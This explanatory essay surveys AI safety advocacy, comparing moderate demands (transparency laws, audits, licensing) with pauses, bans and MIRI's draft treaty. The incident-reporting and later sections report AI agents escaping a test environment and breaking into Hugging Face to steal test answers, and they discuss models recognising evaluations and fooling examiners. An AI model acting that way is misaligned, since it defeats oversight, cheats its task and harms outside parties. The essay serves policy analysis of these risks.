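# Moderate versus maximal demands in AI safety advocacy

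## What AI safety advocates ask governments to do

AI safety advocates want governments to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, including the danger that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. They include charities, lobbying groups, academics and some executives at the companies building these systems, and they disagree about what to ask for. Some make moderate demands, for rules such as a duty to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would let development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) continue. Others make maximal demands, for governments to stop or forbid a kind of AI development through a pause, a ban or a treaty. Between these are staged demands, for rules that build the power to slow or stop development later, or that stop it only if a stated condition is met.

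On 10 November 2026, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported a public dispute among advocates over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the developers with the best claim to be responsible in the lead. This differs somewhat from the dispute over weak and strong laws. Someone who wants all developers to stop can still lobby for incident reporting in the meantime, and someone who wants a careful company to lead can favour strict regulation. The two disputes are related, however, because anyone who relies on a responsible leader has a reason to resist rules that would halt the leader's work.

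Much of the argument that autumn concerned Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In October Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine recent actions by the company that troubled him, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the exchange. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion and a change to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its written commitment to tie further development to safety measures. The new version dropped the unilateral promise to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered that a good part of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argued that a company that shows how to build the technology responsibly raises standards across the industry, and that it has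 far more influence if it works at the frontier.

The main question is how large a lead a careful developer can hold and what it would do with it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by a critic writing as CA23 (2026), reconstructs the company's plan as a race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, followed by a pause in which it uses its lead for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). CA23 grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month. The plan depends on the size of that lead, though the figure is one writer's estimate. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, also has a side in the dispute. On 18 November, its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement that faults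 the company for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) acknowledged that the center led that statement.

### From published plans to a treaty

The weakest demands concern information. New York's RAISE Act, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes as a transparency bill, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protection, which forbids companies from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers. Transparency laws like these do not require a company to get approval before building or releasing a model.

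Audits add outsiders who check what the company has written. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees US brokerage firms. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that independent testers would examine frontier models for cyber and biological risks, deception, and the ability to get around safeguards. Amodei promised outside evaluators access close to that of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. An audit law would make such promises legally binding.

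Licensing goes further, since the developer must wait for permission. Advocates usually compare it to the regulation of medicines. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which bars companies from selling a drug until it has passed clinical trials and independent experts have approved it. He describes this as a strict ban on whatever has not yet passed (Tegmark 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). Under a weaker version, companies may release models unless an official steps in. The US government used a power of this kind in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Fable model, and had lifted the restrictions by early July (Center for AI Safety newsletter archive). How useful a blocking power is depends on the standard of proof. Calvin complained, among other things, that a draft federal bill Anthropic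 shared with Congress in autumn 2026 seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a system, while displacing significant parts of state law.

A conditional slowdown ties the pace of development to the state of safety work. In his September essay, Amodei argued that capabilities were improving faster than safety research could follow and that developers should leave time for it to catch up. He insisted that slowing down does not mean stopping. A law along these lines would require developers to hold back a more capable system until its safety measures were ready.

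A pause is a temporary halt. The best-known example was proposed in an open letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk signed and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) covered. The proposal was a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Developers would have had to stop larger training runs, but models already in use would have remained available.

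A ban forbids a kind of AI with no end date. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing so. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put a ban into US law. The definition is a weak point. An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark's essay objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what separates work on it from work on AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. Tegmark argues that the wording can wait until the political will exists. He cites laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators settled who counts as a child only after broad agreement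 that some ban was necessary. Another commenter noted that the statement does not mention legislation. A moratorium can hold without a law, as when biologists kept to one on recombinant DNA research in 1975 by consensus.

A national ban binds only companies within that country's reach, so many of its supporters also want a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which states would cap the size of training runs and monitor AI chips. A treaty binds governments, which raises the problem of countries that refuse to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, addressed that problem in *Time* in 2023, writing that enforcement might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

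The order from weak to strong is only approximate. A six-month pause could restrict a developer less than a licensing system under which no model ever qualifies. If the test is demanding enough, licensing has the same effect as a ban. Tegmark acknowledges this possibility when he writes that superintelligence would have to wait until it met the agreed standards, and that people dispute whether it ever could.

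### Who asks for what

Encode mainly asks for transparency rules, and it campaigned for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Two other American groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, spent much of 2025 opposing proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In effect, they were defending moderate rules that already existed or might soon. People who support such measures can still be wary of AI companies, as Calvin's criticism of Anthropic shows.

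Groups that make maximal demands differ more than their opponents tend to notice. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI wants an international pause until developers can show that their systems are safe, while Stop AI wants nobody ever to build superintelligence. A commenter on Tegmark's essay placed all three on the same side and said that they differ about what to do once a moratorium is in place. Some advocates think this difference doesn't matter yet, because "never" and "not until it is safe" lead to identical advice for the next several years. One commenter replied that a person who hopes for safe superintelligence eventually might refuse to back measures that would make it permanently impossible.

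The Future of Life Institute has moved toward maximal demands. It organised the 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause, and then the 2025 statement, which sets no time limit. MIRI is at the maximal end of the scale. Its president, Nate Soares, said in an NPR report carried by KPBS (2025) that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

Tegmark sorts the field into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members, he says, consider superintelligence inevitable because of capitalism, lack of regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should get there first. Camp B does not want to race at all. Tegmark uses the two public statements to tell the camps apart. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. Tegmark invited the chief executive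 of every US frontier company to sign the 2025 statement, but none did. He says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding standards.

The test identifies a real disagreement, but it is a less reliable guide to legislation. Amodei declines to leave the race, yet he says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, which is binding, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Encode asks for moderate laws without wanting any company to win. One commenter complained that Tegmark's scheme had no place for his own view, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Others worried that assigning people to camps could harden their positions, and pointed to American climate politics, where doubt grew along party lines even as the evidence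 mounted. A defender of the essay thought the labels were worth that risk, because an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it hides the choice that matters most.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) distinguishes people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by present-day chatbots and deepfakes, and people concerned with business or national security. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Its illustration shows Amodei beside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Party labels help little, because Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren have ended up on the same side of an AI bill (Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*). These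 accounts group people by beliefs and loyalties, but people who share a belief can still want different laws.

### Strength, alarm and position

How strong a demand is, how alarming a risk its supporters describe, and whether they work inside or outside institutions are separate matters. The 2023 extinction statement named about the gravest possible risk but asked for no particular law. Amodei's September essay warned that, in an extreme case, autonomous systems could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and it proposed testing and a slower pace as the remedy. Conversely, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, researchers in what people call AI ethics favour regulation but tend to think that others have overstated the speed of progress, and have often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction or a distraction.

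Some demands for a halt have little to do with superintelligence. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, a New York politician who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, also supports a moratorium on building data centers. His position is therefore moderate on model safety but maximal on construction. Sources can also differ on how strong a single law is. Transformer classed the RAISE Act as a transparency bill, while Axios called it "sweeping".

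An advocate's position as an insider or outsider is just as poor a guide to their demands. ControlAI seeks its prohibition partly through popular video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views by April 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also briefs legislators in private, as insiders ordinarily do. Alarm also comes from within the AI companies. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and public attention to the subject surged.

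Advocates disagree about whether such attention helps. In a debate collected in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, one writer called the pursuit of attention "salience-fishing" and warned that it makes politics more volatile in ways that the people seeking it cannot control. Alexander McCoy replied that people in AI circles have too little faith in democracy and in ordinary people's ability to understand their own interests. Supporters of either modest laws or a ban could take either view.

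Much of this draws on the idea of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming unreasonable. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who held that politicians mostly choose among positions the public already accepts, and that advocates do better to change what the public accepts than to press politicians to go beyond it. The window limits what someone drafting a bill this year can ask for, but Tegmark plans to build the will for a ban first and settle the wording afterwards, which assumes that a campaign can move the window.

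## The case for modest demands

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, thinks advocates have put too much faith in moving the Overton window. In a 2024 exchange on an online forum, he argued that they overlook the ways a radical proposal can backfire. He wrote that the window metaphor makes this hard to see, because nobody who tries to open a window closes it by accident. He preferred the metaphor of a ratchet, in which each rule is hard to undo and makes a stronger one easier to pass. In his view, the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and also reduce what is left to ask for.

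Levin's main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told developers of the largest models to report to the government. This minor rule gave an office the job of collecting information about frontier models and the legal authority to do it, and the office's staff would gain experience in handling that information. Lawmakers could later expand the office and its powers more easily than they could create them, and officials would come to see it as normal for the government to have such information. Levin doubted that any of this would exist if advocates had worked only on their ideal policy.

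Levin also argued that one extreme idea can discredit everyone on the same side, because policymakers have little time and quickly judge a proposal by how credible its backers seem and how many people agree with it. He said he regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters", a reference to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but at other times people cited it as evidence that those who worry about AI want crazy things and are not worth listening to. Radical requests also take more explaining and tend to be procedurally harder. Congress can amend the existing export control law fairly simply, whereas a new agency to license training runs would be unfamiliar and complicated to set up. Levin admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and he thought an ideal movement might use both strategies.

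Another participant, Akash, thought that advocates discredit themselves mainly by being uninformed or wasting people's time, and said that none of the policymakers he had asked complained about radical ideas. He also warned that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to make ordinary rules sound extreme. Levin replied that one could say this about the opponents of anything, and that groups with radical strategies have their own incentives to play down practical constraints.

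A commenter with long experience in Washington thought Levin had misread Congress. The commenter wrote that it passes fewer bills than in any modern period, and that the system favours big requests because the bills that do pass are either transformative, like the Affordable Care Act, or enormous packages that Congress cannot avoid passing. Official figures support the premise that few bills pass. Between January and August 2026 members introduced more than 5,000 bills and 34 public bills became law, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). But this doesn't quite show that the system favours big requests, because small ones still get through if someone can attach them to a large bill, as the commenter had acknowledged. In The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025), GovTrack, a site that follows legislation,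 counted 61 signed laws for 2025, and 196 enacted bills once it included those folded into larger ones. The annual defence act alone carried 40, including one on first aid kits for police. Neither count separates out AI safety, where the main American laws so far have come from the states.

Levin's own example, Biden's executive order, did not last. President Trump revoked it, and the government eventually abandoned the federal reporting rule proposed under it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that the rule would have obliged about five companies to send one email each every few months. A ratchet only works if the steps are hard to reverse, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, so the example is evidence against executive action more than against small laws. A critic quoted in *Shift resources to advocacy now*, one of a series of posts on AI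 governance, thought the order had even made it harder to pass the further policies it needed. The other person in that exchange replied that the order had brought the regulation of training, as well as of released products, into the Overton window.

A harsher objection is that opponents concede nothing in return for modest demands. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Large technology companies fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it. The essay questions whether the industry would let any worthwhile policy pass if it opposed even that bill so strongly. The governor did sign SB 53, which requires less, a year later, so some policy could pass.

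### What weak rules do by themselves

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) gives the fullest list of direct benefits. He would prefer a strong international agreement against building superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, but asks how much lighter rules would help in the meantime. He expects them to do little directly about AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. He thinks they would help mostly by revealing danger early and by putting in place what such a ban would need anyway. For instance, regulators cannot enforce a ban unless they know who can build advanced systems.

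Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They show officials and the public what models can do, and a later law could use the results to decide when a developer must shut a model down. Dickens considers them one of the better light measures but thinks many advocates overrate them. A test does not make a model safe, and it gives companies a target to train towards. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and he reasons that an AI clever enough to kill everyone could fool its examiners. One commenter on his essay suggested copying intelligence agencies, which compare several independent sources because it is hard to deceive them all. For AI, these might be adversarial tests, behaviour in ordinary use, and repeat studies by separate teams. This would improve the evidence, but somebody would still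 need the power to act on it. A rule that forced developers to shut down models that failed would be far stronger than anything legislators have passed.

A duty to publish a safety framework ensures that each company has one and lets outsiders press for improvements. Dickens calls this a minor win. Most frontier companies already publish frameworks, but he considers these woefully inadequate and expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might help, or it might lead them to write frameworks that commit them to nothing. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI and now leads an organisation that promotes auditing, makes a similar complaint about the state laws in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*. He wrote in early 2026 that SB 53 requires a company to publish some sort of policy "even if it's garbage", and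 that the RAISE Act will add only that the policy be detailed. Nobody outside the company had to check whether it followed its policy. Winter and Bullock accept that publication is only a start and want independent auditors to judge the plan and the company's compliance with it.

Dickens describes whistleblower protection as a free win, though he expects its effect on extinction risk to be small. Employees who can speak safely may expose dangerous conduct, which would increase the political will for strong rules. But as Winter and Bullock point out, SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed something alarming might not be protected.

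He is less hopeful about incident reporting because it depends on luck. An incident may never happen, may go undetected, or may come too late. An incident in July 2026 showed both the promise and the weakness of such rules. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty under state law to report it. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed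 to elicit the behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company would have to establish all of that before it had any duty to report, even though the purpose of a report is to find such things out.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and informed the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A month later, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. This is close to the path Dickens describes, in which a frightening event becomes public and builds support for a stronger rule. But the disclosure was voluntary, so little of this can be credited to the law.

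Security rules aim to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. If rivals cannot catch up by theft, the leading developers are under less pressure and can more easily agree to slow down. Criminals would also find it harder to obtain dangerous systems. Dickens thinks such rules would be very good if they were feasible, but he doubts that effective ones would count as weak, because they would have to be highly restrictive. Even the best current security cannot keep out sophisticated thieves. Winter and Bullock propose a gentler start, with voluntary federal standards that companies would have to meet to qualify for government grants or contracts.

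Dickens's list also includes export controls on AI chips, which he expects to slow development abroad and reduce competition. He calls them the closest thing to a free win, because safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress both like them, and chip makers are the only powerful group that does not. A commenter objected that export controls damage the prospects for international cooperation, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a treaty. Dickens could not see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve unless the government also restricted training.

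Overall, he thinks weak rules are good and strong ones "a lot better", so he would put extra effort into strong ones. He does not think advocates always have to choose. No stronger bill was competing with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and a group that campaigns for a ban could endorse either with little downside beyond confusing a few supporters. Advocates face a harder choice over how to divide their staff and time.

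### The advantage of an informed audience

Some moderates claim that their work helps them think more clearly. Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues this in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, drawing on his experience at Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the danger from AI systems. He defines a moderate as someone who looks for relatively cheap measures that AI companies could adopt and tries to persuade them to spend a little more on safety. Radicals, in his usage, seek costly restrictions on how companies develop AI.

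Shlegeris spends much of his time talking to AI company staff, who know enough about the technology and their firms to notice if he bluffs. When they attack the weak parts of his arguments, he looks for better evidence, and he expects to learn from them. He does not need to go viral or sound more certain than he is. He argues that radicals mostly address policymakers and members of the public who know little about the subject and engage with it only briefly. He finds that people who work on radical policy often seem sloppy in their thinking and repeat slogans for their side. A PauseAI volunteer replied that this did not match their experience. Another reader agreed with Shlegeris but argued that the case for taking the risk seriously is strong enough that advocates can win by telling only the truth.

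Shlegeris had not settled on an overall view, and he says the advantage is not in itself a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies, and thinks working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement. He also concedes that he mostly treats being a moderate and working with company staff as the same thing. Someone who lobbies for a modest law is a moderate in the ordinary sense but may never work with company staff. Shlegeris thinks many of the benefits also apply when officials know their own field well, but a legislator hearing about AI for the first time is the uninformed audience he describes. His argument therefore applies better to persuading companies than to most campaigns for legislation.

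Several readers replied that an informed audience can still be the wrong one. One compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Another said that physicists also have well-informed colleagues and good feedback, but that doesn't make physics the right place to look for a way to govern AI. It is also easier to work out how a company might spend a small safety budget than how to change the government of a whole technology. Others worried that because company staff correct a moderate's errors from their own point of view, the moderate may come to share their assumptions and accept the limits they regard as fixed. Friendship also makes it harder to believe that people are doing harm, which one commenter considered the basic cause of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. A defender answered that moderates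 mostly deal with safety researchers, who are not generally the ones doing harm.

Yudkowsky attacked the record of moderates at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He cited a report that gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, and argued that people had accepted it because it sounded reasonable. Other readers pointed out that the report had very wide margins of error and dated from 2020, before moderates were pressing companies for specific changes. One reader distinguished moderate strategies from moderate beliefs, since a person with alarming views can still work for small changes. This answers part of Yudkowsky's charge, but it leaves open whether asking for small changes for years makes a person's beliefs more moderate.

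A reader asked what the approach had achieved. The reply was that AI companies now study, and to some extent plan to use, AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm a system can do even if it is working against its developers. A sceptic thought companies would probably have done this anyway, because the basic idea is obvious.

### Mistakes that are hard to correct

The remaining argument for modest demands rests on uncertainty about AI's future. Winter and Bullock hold that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it. Because rules tend to persist once adopted, a government that commits early to a strict system may find it hard to change course. Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on expert staff, testing,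 and the power to collect information.

Some advocates of modest demands cite SB 1047 to show how quickly a rule can go out of date. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new act to change the figure, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster. The example supports flexible drafting more than weak rules. The threshold would have been too narrow to cover some powerful models, and the definition of an incident in the state transparency laws is too narrow as well. Legislators can write a modest rule badly too, and it may be just as hard to fix.

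Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that pausing AI at home and putting off the treaty would be harder to undo. He expects a coalition broad enough to pass a pause in Congress to make this error because the domestic victory is easy. Investors, engineers and computing power would then regroup abroad, possibly under governments that democratic pressure cannot reach. He argues that even a person who cares only about catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the version politics is likely to produce would leave the world less safe.

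The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people who urge this kind of caution misjudge the stakes. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too heavily is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, since a clumsy rule will usually just slow development more than intended. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

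Her reply answers the fear of lost benefits well, but it does not fully answer Leicht, who worries that a national pause would move development elsewhere rather than slow it everywhere. Winter and Bullock likewise doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe while authoritarian states carried on, and they add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest against a halt in one country, where its strength depends on how easily development could move. It is weaker against an agreement that actually bound every country able to build frontier AI, though Winter and Bullock consider such a treaty a bad idea and see no realistic chance of one soon.

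### How much time the case needs

In 2024, Levin thought timing would affect the choice of strategy only if advanced AI was about three years away. He granted that if advocates had no time to build on small wins, they would do better to take a 2% chance on the policy they think would actually work. With five years, he thought, some progress in 2024 and 2026 would put them in a better position to get what they wanted by 2029. The federal reporting rule has since disappeared, and the state transparency laws are now the main American gains that advocates could build on. The extreme case in Amodei's September essay could arrive within a year, which would leave almost no time to build on earlier gains.

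Leicht's alternative to a pause also needs time. He would begin with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, use what governments learn to build a market of independent assessors, and then make targeted rules for the failures those assessors find. He thinks this could be in place within months to years, but each step depends on information from the one before. Winter and Bullock say that building a capable institution takes years, so they want to start at once. If AI advances faster than that, its staff will not be ready. A ban would need many of the same people to enforce it, so a shortage of time would hinder maximal demands too.

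Brundage expects little time but still favours regulation short of a halt. In late 2024 he called for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. When that did not happen, he lowered his aim to removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower pace would have allowed, though he was not sure even this was possible. He still recommends strengthening SB 53 and the RAISE Act and seeking a federal compromise quickly.

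The argument that small rules can grow into large ones depends heavily on having several years for that to happen. Whistleblower protection, incident reports and cheap safety measures inside companies can help much sooner, but Dickens expects weak rules to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly on their own.

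## The case for demanding a pause, a ban or a treaty

People who ask for a halt object to modest demands mainly because a company can obey every transparency law now in force and still build a superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and knowledge would cause human extinction, whoever built it. If they are right, publishing a safety plan would not make the project less deadly, and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours would not help after an incident that killed everyone.

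Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's argument that AI progress will not stop at human ability. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They also argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why they expect this. A model's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of weights that training sets automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. A system far more capable than people, with goals different from theirs, might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of what it was doing.

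The same reasoning counts against stronger rules such as licensing. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. If so, a licensing office could not honestly approve any application.

Many experts reject the premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. MIRI's team answers that even a 10% risk would be intolerable in any other industry. A risk that high is a good reason for governments to do much more than they do now, but it does not show that only a halt would be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 10% presumably thinks alignment will probably succeed, and may expect testing and a slower pace to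 remove much of the remaining risk.

### What the proposed agreement would require

Members of both houses of Congress have asked Yudkowsky and Soares which laws would help. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes laws that are easier to pass today, and work mainly as stepping stones, from harder ones, such as a treaty, that would address the core of the problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

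Scher and colleagues published the fullest version in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its fifteen articles in plain language. The United States and China would start the agreement and other countries would join. A council, initially only those two countries, would decide by unanimous consent, and a technical body under it would carry out inspections and update the limits.

The draft's main limit is on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Developers could train freely below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body could pause a run that alarmed it. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. A lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. GPT-4 was the first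 model to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and about 30 had done so by 2025. New models would therefore be trained with less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4, although people could keep using existing ones.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab. Monitoring new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Finding the chips already in use is harder and would take intelligence work, power consumption records and whistleblowers.

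The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep unmonitored groups from gaining the same abilities. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate the limit would drop below one chip within a year.

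If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and end the attack once the work stopped. These terms put the threat that made Yudkowsky's *Time* article notorious into treaty language, and add a review by the council of whether the force was necessary and proportionate.

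The draft partly answers the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it, because an inspector can count chips and operations without defining it. But the research rules still have this problem, because they cover training methods that would significantly increase capabilities "toward superintelligent performance". Someone would have to decide which papers and experiments those words covered, and company lawyers would look for gaps. Compute limits are also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so they set the limits low.

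Verification raises a question about freedom as well as feasibility. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in November 2026, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people would control it. They do not expect anyone to build one soon, so this argument is strongest against critics who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

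How far Hodak is right depends on how well the research ban works. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and a few laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check on them. If algorithms kept improving despite the ban, home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous training. The MIRI team says that monitoring those computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible.

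### Countries that carry on

Advocates of a halt mostly agree that one country cannot achieve it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. PauseAI would like the United States, or even California, to pause first, but it wants a treaty because it does not expect any country or company to give up its advantage for long unless others do the same.

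A treaty would still leave out some countries. MIRI argues that it can work without them if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, because they could then detect and deter a project elsewhere. This is plausible for countries that have to import their chips, but it does not help if China refuses to join. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI has since compiled Chinese statements going back to 2017 that show a willingness to take part in global AI governance. These statements are somewhat encouraging, but they do not show that China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

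Some supporters of a global pause object to companies stopping before there is an agreement. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) supports working for a worldwide halt, but if that fails, he wants careful companies to use whatever lead they have for alignment research. He thinks a company that simply stops may give up that fallback while barely raising the chance of a global pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that a company could stop on its own, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. The company would lose less this way, but its pause would also end sooner if competitors ignored it.

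### Why they think small laws come too late

Levin's ratchet takes years to work, and MIRI's staff doubt there is enough time. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, though they would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Two decades would leave ample time to pass a series of small laws, but a year or two would not, and legislators cannot know in advance how long they have.

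*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists what happened in the year after the book came out. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation state. AI agents began to escape OpenAI's controls in May, and by July they were breaking into other companies, including Hugging Face. These events show that developers were losing control of systems well short of superintelligence, and that abilities that had recently seemed remote were arriving quickly. They are weaker evidence about when superintelligence might arrive.

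Delay could also make a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and governments to build secret facilities as they realise what is at stake. They also want a halt before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that, inspectors would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive. If Mythos or a successor is such a system, a treaty signed now would already need rules that the 2025 draft lacks.

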